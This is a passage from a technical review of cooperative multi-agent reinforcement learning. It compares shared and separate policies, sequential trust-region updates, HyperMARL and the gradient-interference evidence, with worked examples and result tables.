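For a random policy, the reason is the curvature of the expected reward. The expected reward is linear in any one agent's probabilities, so it has no curvature when only that agent changes. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along perpendicular directions, sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and moving in the corresponding direction raises the reward. For the taxis, the eigenvalues are −2 and 2. If they are all zero, the proof uses a larger group of agents whose joint change affects the reward. Such a group exists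 because non-degeneracy rules out games where the agents' random choices make no difference.

A deterministic optimum is more stable under small policy changes. If every agent moves a small probability δ away from its chosen action, the team's loss from single deviations is proportional to δ, while any benefit from two agents deviating together is proportional to δ². For small enough δ, the loss is larger than the benefit.

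This argument depends on single deviations lowering the reward, so non-degeneracy also requires that at most one agent be indifferent between its chosen action and another. Emmons and colleagues give a game that violates this condition. Two agents earn 1 if either chooses *a*, slightly more than 1 if one chooses *b* and the other *c*, and −10 if both choose *b* or both choose *c*. The best shared policy is to always choose *a*. The agents can improve on it if one moves a little probability to *b* and the other a little to *c*, since neither move lowers the reward by itself and the two together sometimes raise it.

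To estimate how common unstable optima are, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of game generators, to produce 100 games for every combination of two to five agents and two to five actions. In the random games, they drew each payoff uniformly between −100 and 100, regardless of which agent took which action. For each game, they ran two local search methods ten times each from random starting points and treated the best of the 20 resulting shared policies as the optimum.

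The best shared policy was random, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the randomly generated games, depending on the number of agents and actions. The lowest figure, 36 of 100 games, came from games with two agents and two actions. Such a game has three payoffs, and the best shared policy is random exactly when the payoff for choosing different actions is the largest. The probability of this is one third, close to the observed 36%.

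In a second class, coordination games, agents always earned the highest payoffs by choosing the same action, and none of the optima were unstable. The 36% to 60% range therefore describes games with no particular structure. It does not predict how often the problem occurs in robotics or StarCraft, and it counts unstable optima without measuring how much reward separate policies would add.

Local search also missed good shared policies. A single run found the best known policy in up to 93% of the small random games, but in only 24% of some larger coordination games. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves that finding an equilibrium in which interchangeable agents act alike is CLS-complete for team games, which places it among the hardest problems in a class that methods like gradient ascent can solve,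 though possibly very slowly. Without the symmetry requirement, anyone with the full payoff table can find an equilibrium by picking the highest entry.

### A trap for separate policies

Separate policies leave the taxis' saddle point easily, but they can also get stuck. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, 1 + ε if one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and 0 otherwise.

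A shared policy has the best chance of earning the higher reward when it chooses *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* with probability 0.9. The probability that exactly one robot chooses *b* is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387. When ε is small, the robots do better if they all choose *a*. Because this solution is deterministic and any robot that deviates alone reduces the reward to 0, small simultaneous changes to the robots' policies also lower the expected reward. Gradient learning therefore brings separate policies that start close to this solution back to it.

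The agents can miss a large reward. Having every agent choose *a* remains the best shared policy as long as 0.387 × (1 + ε) is below 1, so the divided team's reward of 1 + ε can be as high as about 2.58. If it were 2.5, the policy gain would be 1.5, and separate policies copied from the best shared policy would achieve none of that gain.

The outcome depends on the starting point. If every robot starts by choosing among the three actions with equal probability, exactly one *b* and nine *c*s is ten times as likely as ten *a*s. Gradient ascent then moves all ten robots towards *c*. If the robots have separate policies with slight initial differences, one robot later switches to *b* and the team reaches the best outcome. A shared policy from the same start ends up choosing *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* with probability 0.9, which earns less than if every robot chose *a*.

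Both theorems assume that agents choose among a finite number of actions and can give each action any probability. The first proof moves a tiny probability onto one distant action. A Gaussian policy, which draws a continuous action such as a motor force from a bell curve, cannot do this because its mean must pass through the values in between. The results also concern random choices between complete plans. A network that draws a new random action at each step can represent the same behaviour if it stores its past observations and actions, but otherwise it may not be able to. Training can also stall at weights that no small adjustment improves, even though a better policy lies nearby, and the theorems do not apply there.

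### Simultaneous updates that undo each other

Separate policies have their own difficulty because each agent may respond to teammates that are about to change. Suppose both taxis toss fair coins and the work trip then becomes slightly more valuable. Each taxi's best response is now to go to work, but if both switch, the reward falls from 1.5 to about 1.

In simulations of the random games with unstable optima, Emmons and colleagues changed the payoffs by a tiny amount, in the most damaging way, and let every agent switch to its best response at once. The expected reward fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game.

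Kuba and colleagues give an example with continuous actions. Two agents draw numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ from normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is *a*₁ × *a*₂. The expected reward is μ₁μ₂, which is −0.0625 when the means start at −0.25 and 0.25. The first agent should raise its mean because the second's is positive, and the second should lower its mean because the first's is negative.

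Trust region methods limit how far a policy can move in one update, usually by capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. The limit in this example is 0.5, which allows each mean to move by 1. If both agents take the full step at once, their means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward drops to −0.5625. If the first agent moves before the second computes its update, the second uses the first's new mean of 0.75 and raises its own mean to 1.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.9375.

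The expected reward falls because the steps are too large. If both means move by *d* at once, it becomes −(*d* − 0.25)², which is an improvement for any *d* below 0.5. Small simultaneous steps therefore help at first, but from this starting point they bring both means to zero and stop there, at another saddle point.

### Updating one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues turn the second procedure into a general method, based on what they call the advantage decomposition lemma. The advantage of a joint action is the return expected after taking it minus the return expected under the current policies. The lemma splits it into one term per agent:

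*A*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *A*₁(*a*₁) + *A*₂(*a*₁, *a*₂) + … + *A*ₙ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).

The term *A*ₘ is the extra return from agent *m*'s action, given the actions of earlier agents, while later agents follow their current policies. Each term is the difference between two successive expectations, so the intermediate values cancel when we add the terms. The lemma holds for any common reward and any order of agents.

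When two taxis each toss a fair coin, the joint action "Auto to work, Mobile home" is worth 2 and the average is 1.5, so its advantage is 0.5. Auto's term is 0 because going to work is worth 1.5 on average before Mobile chooses, so Mobile's term is the full 0.5.

In each round, the algorithm orders the agents randomly. The first agent chooses a new policy that maximises its expected term minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. Each later agent does the same, given the new policies of the agents before it. An agent that keeps its old policy contributes zero, so no contribution needs to be negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's return rises by at least the sum of these contributions.

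The expected return therefore never falls from one round to the next, and any joint policy that the algorithm keeps returning arbitrarily close to is a Nash equilibrium. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, an exact solution to each agent's maximisation problem and a fixed positive probability for every update order.

The two practical algorithms relax these conditions. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence and estimates the advantages from samples. Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO) uses PPO's simpler clipping rule. Even the exact algorithm is guaranteed only to improve and to reach an equilibrium, which can be far from the best team outcome. The taxis' coin tosses and the solution in which all ten robots choose *a* are both equilibria.

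### The taxis under sequential updates

Exact sequential updates do not move the taxis away from 1/2. Suppose they play their game repeatedly with a discount factor above 0. Auto updates first, and its expected advantage is zero whatever it does, because Mobile chooses each option with probability 1/2. Any change would incur the penalty, so Auto keeps its policy. Mobile then keeps its policy for the same reason. The return never falls and the taxis are at an equilibrium, so both guarantees hold even though the team earns 1.5 out of a possible 2 per round.

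If the taxis play only once, the discount factor is 0 and so is the penalty in Kuba and colleagues' formula. Auto is then indifferent between its policies, so the outcome depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If Auto picks work, Mobile chooses home and the taxis earn 2.

When the taxis start away from 1/2, updating them in sequence works better than updating them simultaneously. If both start at 0.6 and take gradient steps of size 0.1, simultaneous updates move both to 0.58, and they remain equal all the way to the saddle point. In sequence, Auto moves to 0.58 first, and Mobile then responds by moving to 0.584. This difference can then grow. Sampled advantages also create differences, so practical versions of the algorithm should not stay at 1/2 for long. A deterministic trap, such as all ten robots choosing *a*, is a more serious problem for these versions because small differences there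 die out.

### Noisy estimates and step sizes

Sequential updates have a statistical drawback, which *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) examines. The agents collect their data with their old policies, before the round begins. When a later agent updates, the algorithm has to reweight this data to reflect the earlier agents' new policies, so it multiplies each sample's weight by the ratio of new to old probability for every earlier agent's action. If 16 earlier agents have each made their action 1.5 times as likely, the sample's weight is 1.5¹⁶ ≈ 657.

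Le and Ta prove that the expected weight can grow exponentially with the number of agents that have already updated. When they trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the advantage estimates reached 10⁶. They cap the combined weight at 1, so the variance no longer grows with team size. The cap biases the estimate, which weakens the bound on improvement. With half the usual number of parallel simulations, and therefore noisier estimates, the capped version outperformed HAPPO in five of six environments.

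The capped algorithm is also guaranteed to reach an approximate equilibrium. After *K* rounds, the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone is of order 1/√*K*. Le and Ta describe it as an open question whether trust region methods can reach the best joint policy when agents act independently. Their own algorithm can fail to do so. It starts every agent from the uniform policy, which in the taxi game is exactly 1/2, and with exact advantages the taxis never leave it.

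The answer changes if agents act in turn. When Mobile can see that Auto has chosen work, going home earns 2 and going to work earns 1, so Mobile's gradient points toward going home even while Auto still chooses between the two at random with equal probability. Le and Ta cite a proof that sequential updates converge to the best joint policy when each agent can respond to the actions of the agents before it. Their own setting excludes this because agents would have to communicate while acting.

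The size of each agent's step also affects where training ends. HATRPO gives every agent the same limit on divergence. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026) instead sets a total limit for the team and divides it among the agents. One version favours agents with the most improvement per unit of divergence, and the other favours agents with the highest expected advantage.

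Two new versions of HATRPO were compared with the original in a game where two agents with Gaussian policies choose numbers between 0 and 7. The reward has a lower peak, which the agents start near, and a higher one around (5, 5). The original, which sets equal limits on how much each agent's policy can change per update, stopped near (2, 1). Both new versions gave the first agent larger steps and reached the higher peak.

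In this game, HATRPO stopped at (2, 1), which is not even an equilibrium. Using the published reward formula and the policies' standard deviation of 1.15, and ignoring the limits on the actions, the expected reward there is about 0.51. The first agent could raise it to about 0.66 by moving its mean from 2 to 5 while the second agent stayed where it was. HATRPO did not find this move because the expected reward falls slightly before it rises. With a finite set of actions, the agent could have shifted a little probability straight to 5, but a Gaussian policy cannot do this, so the equilibrium guarantee does not carry over.

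Shek and colleagues report that, across their experiments, the two versions achieved final performance 25.2% and 22.5% higher than HATRPO's. Larger steps can move a team past a poor optimum, but neither version is guaranteed to reach the best one.

### Labels and symmetry during training

Training a shared network that receives agent labels can also change the taxis' behavior in opposite ways. A small initial difference in how the network responds to the labels can then grow, just as a small difference between separate policies does.

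Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how removing labels affects training. The agents moved on a square grid towards a single goal and shared one network and one store of past experience, although Yamaguchi calls them independent learners. With labels, all the agents often reached the goal on small, sparse grids, but the success rate collapsed as the grids became larger or more crowded. Without labels, the success rate and a measure of training stability barely changed with crowding, and the gradients were often several times larger.

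Yamaguchi concludes that small differences that the labels introduce between agents drive the changes from success to failure. The experiment provides little evidence on whether labels help a team divide its work. Every agent had the same goal and received its own reward for reaching it, so the task did not require different roles. The agents also started in different places, which gave them different observations even without labels. The comparison covered only the two smaller grid sizes in the group that Yamaguchi studied, with 25 training runs per setting instead of 50.

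## Why a shared network with agent labels may fail to learn separate roles

A large enough shared network with agent labels can represent any set of roles, so if it achieves lower reward than separate policies, the problem is in training. Tessera and colleagues attribute the gap largely to gradient interference, in which an update that helps one agent hurts another because both use the same weights. Their method, HyperMARL, uses a second network to generate a set of policy weights for each agent.

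### Two games with opposite demands

Tessera and colleagues extend the coverage game to *n* agents and *n* actions. In their Specialisation game, *k* agents that choose the same action receive 1/*k* each, so an agent whose action is unique receives 1. Each action in use therefore adds 1 to the total reward, and the average reward is the number of distinct actions divided by *n*.

The Synchronisation game rewards agents for choosing the same action. When *k* of the *n* agents choose an action, each of those *k* agents receives 1/(*n* − *k* + 1), which reaches 1 only when everyone agrees. With 16 agents, a single dissenter lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.47.

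In the repeated version of both games, all agents see everyone's previous actions. Tessera and colleagues trained small networks for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and averaged ten runs. As a baseline, the last column of the table adds the expected score of agents that choose actions uniformly at random, calculated from the reward definitions. This score equals 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ in the Specialisation game and (1 − 1/*n*ⁿ)/(*n* − 1) in the Synchronisation game.

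| Game | Agents | Separate policies | Shared, no labels | Shared, with labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
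| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that separate policies do best when actions should differ and shared policies do best when actions should match. Two agents with separate policies did learn to avoid each other, but teams of 16 scored no better than chance in either game. These larger teams had learned almost nothing about dividing the actions, so their lead of 0.64 to 0.13 over the labelled network comes from their policies starting out different.

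The shared policy without labels scored 1/*n* in the Specialisation game, the score it would get if all the agents always chose the same action. As in the coverage-game experiment, the evaluation probably used each agent's most likely action. This method would also guarantee the policy a perfect score in the Synchronisation game, even before training.

The labelled networks may not have learned much either. If four agents all acted alike 40% of the time, and one acted differently from the other three the rest of the time, they would score 0.40 in the Specialisation game and 0.66 in the Synchronisation game. The labelled networks scored almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.67. One pattern of behaviour therefore accounts for both scores, even though the two games reward opposite behaviour.

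One possible reason is that the label is a small part of the input. With 16 agents, the previous actions fill 256 input values, 16 of which are 1 and the rest 0. The label adds 16 values, only one of which is 1. An untrained network therefore tends to treat all the agents alike.

Labels work well in the Specialisation game when agents observe nothing else. In the version played only once, where agents have no previous actions to observe, the labelled network stayed close to the maximum score with up to 32 agents.

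### What the angle between gradients measures

To measure interference, Tessera and colleagues compute the gradient of each agent's loss with respect to the shared weights, and then the cosine of the angle between two agents' gradients:

cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ) = (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ) / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*g*ⱼ‖).

A cosine of 1 means both agents would change the weights in the same direction. At 0, the directions are at right angles (orthogonal), and a small step for one agent leaves the other's loss unchanged. If the cosine is negative, a small step for one agent raises the other's loss.

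In the repeated Specialisation game, the cosines between agents' gradients in the labelled network were negative. When Tessera and colleagues gave the network only the labels, without observations, the cosines rose to nearly 0 and the scores improved at every team size. They conclude that feeding observations and labels into the same network makes the agents' gradients conflict.

This ablation removes the observations, which the agents do not need because a fixed assignment of actions is optimal in the game. Besides changing the gradients, it makes the label the only input and, with 16 agents, shrinks the network from 18,512 weights to 2,128. Either the simpler input or the smaller network could help the network learn roles faster, regardless of the angle between the gradients.

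Learning can also succeed when the cosine between two agents' gradients is negative. Suppose a shared network gives each taxi a score for the work trip by adding *k* observation weights, which apply equally to both taxis, and one weight for the taxi's label. Auto's score should rise and Mobile's should fall by the same amount. Auto's gradient is then +*c* on every observation weight and on its own label weight, and Mobile's is −*c* on every observation weight and on its own label weight. The cosine between them is −*k*/(*k* + 1), or −0.94 when *k* = 16. But when the two gradients are added, their observation terms cancel and the label weights move apart, which is what the taxis need to specialise.

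Sampling noise makes this cancellation less reliable. If an error *d* changes Auto's gradient from *c* to *c* + *d*, it also shifts every observation weight in proportion to *d*. Together, these shifts change both taxis' scores by *k* times the shift in Auto's label weight. The more inputs the taxis have in common, the more strongly noise moves their scores in the same direction.

When agents train on a common reward, their gradients add up to the gradient of the team's expected return. A small enough step along the exact sum cannot lower that return, however negative the cosines between the agents' gradients are. Opposing gradients can still slow learning by leaving a sum so small that noise easily obscures it, or by cancelling completely at a saddle point.

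### Generating a policy for each agent

HyperMARL keeps observations and labels apart. Observations go into the policy network as usual, while the label goes into a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. If *e*ᵢ is a vector that identifies agent *i*, the agent's policy weights are

θᵢ = *h*(*e*ᵢ).

In the linear version, *h* looks up a row of weights for the agent and adds a vector *b* that all agents share. Without *b*, this would be the same as training separate policies. The second version learns a vector for each agent and passes it through one or more hidden layers, so the agents share almost everything that determines their weights.

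Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights, and the chain rule splits their gradient into two factors per agent:

gradient = *J*₁*Z*₁ + *J*₂*Z*₂ + … + *J*ₙ*Z*ₙ.

*Z*ᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent *i*'s generated weights, averaged over the sampled episodes. *J*ᵢ describes how those weights respond to changes in the hypernetwork, and it contains no sampling noise because it depends on the agent's vector but not on the episodes. Tessera and colleagues argue that HyperMARL therefore averages out noise within each agent before combining the agents' updates, whereas an ordinary labelled network does both at once.

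The factorisation alone cannot explain the benefit, because the gradient of an ordinary labelled network factorises in the same way. Adding a label to the input is equivalent to giving each agent its own biases in the first layer and sharing all the other weights. The network's *J*ᵢ is then also free of sampling noise. Averaging before multiplying by a fixed *J*ᵢ gives the same result as averaging afterwards.

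HyperMARL differs from a shared network with agent labels mainly in how much of the policy can vary between agents. Every generated weight can differ, not just the first layer's biases. In the linear version, each agent's gradient *Z*ᵢ appears once in its own row and once in *b*, and two agents' gradients overlap only in *b*. The cosine between their full gradients is therefore half the cosine between *Z*ᵢ and *Z*ⱼ, so it cannot fall below −0.5.

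### Results on larger tasks

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. Agent labels failed most clearly in Dispersion, where four agents do best by each going to a different piece of food. Separate policies and both versions of HyperMARL reached the best policy within 20 million time steps, while the labelled network was still below the best return after 40 million. The labelled network also did worse than HyperMARL when enlarged to the same number of trainable weights.

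The labelled network's deficit in Dispersion therefore comes from a failure in learning, not a lack of trainable weights. HyperMARL's policy gradients also varied less between samples than the labelled network's, and its agents' policies differed from one another about as much as separate policies did. However, the published settings turn off reward sharing in Dispersion, so the agents in this comparison did not have a common reward.

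In Blind-Particle Spread, agents must find the landmark of their own colour without being able to see what colour they are. The task allows a comparison between the number of agents and the number of roles (rewards closer to zero are better):

| Team | Separate policies | Shared, with labels | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents, 3 equal groups | −415.4 | −429.7 | −397.8 |
| 30 agents, 5 equal groups | −403.4 | −835.2 | −417.7 |

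The labelled network kept up when 30 agents needed three roles but fell far behind when they needed five. With five roles, its results varied widely between runs (95% interval: −1,446 to −534).

On a simulated humanoid controlled by 17 agents, HyperMARL matched methods that gave every agent its own policy, and it was the only shared-network method that learned stably. In Navigation, where agents move to assigned goals, the labelled network did about as well as separate policies when there were two or four agents, even when their goals differed. Tessera and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards made the roles easier to learn there. With eight agents, HyperMARL did better than the other methods.

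The hypernetwork still allowed agents to learn similar behavior when they needed to act alike. The average cosine distance between four agents' learned vectors fell from 1 to 0.88 when they trained to reach the same goal, but stayed at about 1.01 when their goals differed. HyperMARL's final win rates were comparable to those of shared policies on four maps of a StarCraft-like game where shared policies already work well.

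Tessera and colleagues tested the separation of inputs by feeding observations into the hypernetwork along with the agent's vector. Performance fell in both Dispersion and the humanoid task. This supports their design, but the change also makes the hypernetwork's task harder, because it must generate new weights for every observation. A second ablation removed the scaling that makes the generated weights start at a normal size, which had a large effect in the humanoid task and little effect in Dispersion.

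HyperMARL can need many more weights than separate policies. If its last hidden layer has *H* units and each policy has *m* weights, the output layer alone has (*H* + 1)*m* weights, as many as *H* + 1 separate policies. With 64 units, it needs fewer weights than separate policies only in teams of more than 65 agents. Each additional agent adds only a short vector of its own. In the linear version, the number of weights grows in proportion to the size of the team, as it does with separate policies.

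HyperMARL can also be sensitive to its settings. In the StarCraft-like game with 20 agents, its win rate ranged from 9% to 45% at a single learning rate, depending on the size of the agents' vectors and the hidden layers. The ordinary shared policy won 42% of its games.

In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Büchi, Flageat and colleagues ran HyperMARL's original code on their own version of Dispersion. HyperMARL and the plain shared policy both failed, while a method that fixes the amount of diversity in advance completed about 80% of the task. Agents in this version chose continuous movements, whereas those in the original experiment chose from a list of actions, so HyperMARL's success in one version of a task may not carry over to another.

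### One controller for successive phases

A study from outside multi-agent learning casts doubt on interference as a general explanation. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single controller on a series of phases, each with its own dynamics or rewards. The controller is always told which phase is active, and it can use either one network that takes the phase as an input, much like a labelled shared policy, or a specialist network for each phase. Loussouarn and colleagues prove that both options can represent the same behaviour when there is no limit on the networks.

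In the main environment, two high-altitude platforms provide mobile coverage while demand moves between hotspots in a region 300 km across. With 20 phases of 500 steps each, the single network earned a reward of 26.2 per step after 5 million interactions, and the specialists earned 43.3. After 20 million interactions, the rewards were 30.1 and 46.7.

Making the single network larger did not close the gap. Doubling its width lowered its reward from 27.1 to 24.3. Using four hidden layers instead of two raised the reward to 29.5, but using eight lowered it to 23.3. Loussouarn and colleagues conclude that the single network does not fail for lack of parameters, although they note that the 20 specialists still had more weights in total.

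Another of their experiments leaves open the possibility that limited network capacity is part of the problem. They trained a single network to copy the finished specialists, so it did not have to discover good behaviour by trial and error. This network earned only 13.0, while a larger one earned 27.7. Small copying errors can build up over an episode and may explain part of the failure, but the single network evidently had trouble even when it had the right behaviour to imitate.

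To test for destructive interference, Loussouarn and colleagues compared each phase's gradient *g*ₘ with the average gradient *g* that updates the network. A small step of size η changes the phase's objective by about η(*g*ₘ · *g*), so the update harms the phase only if this product is negative. In the trained single networks, between 46% and 60% of phase pairs had gradients with a negative cosine, but the average update harmed at most 2% of phases. PCGrad and CAGrad, two methods that adjust gradients to reduce conflict, raised the reward from 25.5 to 28.9 and 28.1 respectively, closing at most about a fifth of the gap to the specialists.

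Loussouarn and colleagues propose gradient dilution instead. If *M* phases have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the average gradient has a cosine of 1/√*M* with each of them. This is 0.71 for two phases and 0.22 for 20, close to the measured values of 0.68 and 0.20. Each update then combines many unrelated directions and makes little progress in any of them.

Dilution does not fully explain the deficit either. With orthogonal gradients, a shared update improves each phase by 1/*M* as much as a specialist's update would. But specialists that split the same number of interactions each receive 1/*M* as many updates, so the total improvement per phase should be roughly the same. A network with a shared body and a separate output layer for each phase also had almost the same cosines as the single network, but it earned 33.5, compared with 26.2 for the single network.

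The measurements might even reflect noise. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal, and about half of their pairwise cosines are negative. Loussouarn and colleagues estimated the gradients from 1,024 interactions per phase after training, when the useful part of a gradient may be small.

Researchers also disagree about what orthogonal gradients mean. Tessera and colleagues take them to mean that conflict has disappeared. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports that a language model's gradients for two skills are nearly orthogonal, and interprets this as forcing a compromise that suits neither skill. According to *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), part of a network can still have conflict when the cosine between gradients is near 0 for the whole network.

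### Whether the phase results apply to teams

Interference between agents may differ from interference between phases. The right behaviour in one phase depends on the others mainly through the state that one phase passes to the next, whereas an agent's best role depends on what its teammates are doing at the same moment. Several role assignments may be equally good, and an agent's gradient can reverse when a teammate changes role. Conflict could therefore be strongest early in training, before the agents have settled on roles, and would then not show up in measurements of finished networks.

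The phase study also found conditions in which sharing is better. When Loussouarn and colleagues gave a pendulum the same target in all ten phases, the single network scored −1.37 and the specialists −6.01, because each specialist had only a tenth of the data. With widely separated targets, the specialists did slightly better, scoring −1.60 against the single network's −1.69. In the coverage task, the single network scored 31.8 and the specialists 20.9 when phases were shortened from 500 steps to 100. Specialists train only on their own phase, so they do not learn to leave the platforms in a good position for the next one. This problem does not arise when agents act simultaneously for a common reward, because there is no handover between phases.

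The phase study does not refute Tessera and colleagues' account, but it shows that the account needs more evidence, because negative cosines between pairs of agents' gradients do not establish that the combined update harms any agent. A direct test would compare each agent's gradient with the combined update throughout training, in a task where separate policies clearly beat chance. Until then, interference remains a plausible cause of the labelled network's shortfall in Dispersion, alongside noise in the shared weights and the label's small influence at the start of training.

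## Gains measured in trained teams

Amir and colleagues trained teams under the same rewards for which they had calculated the allocation gain, so the measured gains can be compared with the calculated ones. They compared teams with separate policies to teams with a shared policy. Both kinds of team learned with MAPPO, using policy and critic networks with two layers of 256 units. Below, "min/max" means that the outer aggregator is the minimum and the inner one is the maximum, and other pairs are written in the same order.

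### One-step games

In the simplest experiments, each agent chose once how to spend its effort, without observing anything first. Amir and colleagues tested all nine pairs of minimum, mean and maximum. Teams of two played 6 million times and teams of four or eight played 12 million times, in eight or nine training runs per reward. The table shows the average measured gain where the theory predicts one, with the allocation gain in brackets.

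| Reward | Effort | 2 agents, 2 tasks | 4 agents, 4 tasks | 8 agents, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min/mean | indivisible | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.125 (0.125) |
| min/max | indivisible | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| mean/max | indivisible | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.875 (0.875) |
| min/max | divisible | 0.504 (0.5) | 0.690 (0.75) | – |
| mean/max | divisible | 0.496 (0.5) | 0.722 (0.75) | – |

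With indivisible effort, the measured gains equal the allocation gains and do not vary between runs, probably because each agent took its most likely action during evaluation instead of sampling one. The instructions published with Amir and colleagues' code include the commands and seeds for these games, but not the method for choosing actions during evaluation.

With divisible effort, the gains for four agents fall slightly short of the prediction. A fixed shared allocation earns at most 0.25 under min/max, so a gain of 0.690 means the separate policies scored at most 0.94. The worst-covered task determines that score, so a single agent that holds back 6% of its effort can account for the shortfall.

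Small errors like this also produce measured gains where the true gain is zero, as it is under max/max and max/min. Both kinds of team can earn 1 under either reward by putting all their effort into one task. Under max/max, four agents with divisible effort had a measured gain of 0.029, with a standard deviation of only 0.006 across runs. Under max/min, the measured gain was −0.037.

Suppose four separate policies have almost learned to do this, putting 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 of their effort into the same task, while the shared policy puts in 0.97. Under max/max, only the largest effort counts, so the separate policies score 0.99 and appear better. Under max/min, only the smallest counts, so they score 0.96 and appear worse.

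### Eight agents that must agree

The largest negative gain in these games was −0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, when eight agents had to choose the same task (max/min). Under mean/min, which gives a reward of 1/8 for the same behaviour, the gain was −0.094. The policy gain is zero for both rewards, so both losses come from the separate policies' larger learning shortfall.

Agreement is hard to learn because agents rarely reach it by chance. Eight agents can choose among eight tasks in 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ways. Only eight of these put everyone on the same task, so agents that choose at random earn a reward about once in 2.1 million plays, or six times in all of training. When the agents must instead cover every task, 8! = 40,320 combinations earn a reward. Random choices produce one of these about once in 416 plays, so the agents have far more rewards to learn from.

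Agents that sample their actions from a shared policy agree just as rarely at the start. But if the evaluation takes the most probable action, eight copies of one policy always choose the same task and score 1, even before training. The separate policies score 1 only if their eight most probable actions match, and 0 otherwise. An average gain of −0.75 over eight runs would then mean that the separate policies failed in six. Six failures would give a standard deviation of 0.46, consistent with the reported 0.5. Under mean/min, the average gain would be −0.75/8 = −0.094, which Amir and colleagues also report.

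The same two negative values appear in their results for 11 agents and two tasks, although they write that those results match the theory. The values are probably a copying error, because with two tasks agreement earns a reward of 1/2 under mean/min. Each failure would therefore lower the gain by 0.5, and no number of failures in eight or nine runs would give an average of −0.094. Agreement should also be easier to learn, because 11 agents choosing at random between two tasks agree about once in 1,024 plays.

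Amir and colleagues say that longer training brings the eight-agent values to zero, but they do not show those runs. The four-agent game gives this claim some indirect support, since random choices there agree once in 64 plays and the measured gain under max/min was zero after the same 12 million plays.

Longer training might not always be enough, however. If four agents settle on one task and four on another, no agent can earn a reward by switching alone. They can improve only if several happen to try the same task at once, which becomes less likely as their policies become less random.

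### Two agents and two goals

The next experiment adds movement. It is the two-goal navigation task in which Amir and colleagues tested the teammate sensor, and each agent chooses the force that moves it. If agent *i* is at distance *d*ᵢ₁ from goal 1 and *d*ᵢ₂ from goal 2, its effort on goal 1 is

*r*ᵢ₁ = *d*ᵢ₂ / (*d*ᵢ₁ + *d*ᵢ₂),

and its effort on goal 2 is 1 − *r*ᵢ₁. An agent 1 metre from goal 1 and 3 metres from goal 2 therefore has efforts of 0.75 and 0.25. The team receives a reward at every time step. Under min/max, it does best with one agent at each goal, and under max/min, with both at the same goal.

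After 30 million time steps, the average gain over nine runs was positive for only two of the nine rewards, as the theory predicts. It was 0.21 (standard deviation 0.03) for min/max and smaller for mean/max. In the one-step game with two agents and divisible effort, the gain is 0.5 for both rewards. The gains differ here partly because the agents need time to reach the goals.

Amir and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rewards to learning. Under mean/max, any allocation that both agents share earns 0.5, so many shared policies do equally well. Under min/max, a shared allocation earns 0.5 only if it divides effort equally between the goals. They say the best shared policy steers both agents to the midpoint, which shared policies seldom learn to do. By the effort formula, however, the agents could earn 0.5 at any point equally far from both goals.

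If this explanation is right, part of the min/max gain comes from a learning shortfall in the shared policy. Yet in the first version of their paper, Amir and colleagues called the positive gains "theoretically irreducible". An allocation gain is irreducible in the sense that no identical team can achieve it, but better training could reduce a measured gain that includes a shortfall. Adding the teammate sensor also made the min/max gain fade, even though the reward stayed the same.

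With separate policies, the agents took sharply diverging paths instead of heading straight to their goals. The effort formula alone explains this, though Amir and colleagues attribute it to a reward that encourages diversity. Effort on a goal depends on how near it is compared with the other goal, so an agent equally far from both raises its effort on goal 1 fastest by moving parallel to the line between the goals. A single agent rewarded only for its effort on goal 1 would have the same reason to swerve.

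The measured gain was negative for max/min and max/mean, which both give the highest reward when the agents gather at one goal. Agents with separate policies again took longer to agree on a goal. Amir and colleagues expect more training to close this gap too, but this is a prediction for goal capture.

### Tag and football

In the tag experiment, two learning agents chase two programmed opponents through randomly placed obstacles. An agent's effort on an opponent is 1 if it has caught that opponent by the current time step and 0 otherwise. The team receives the min/max reward at every step once it has caught both opponents, so catching them early increases its total reward.

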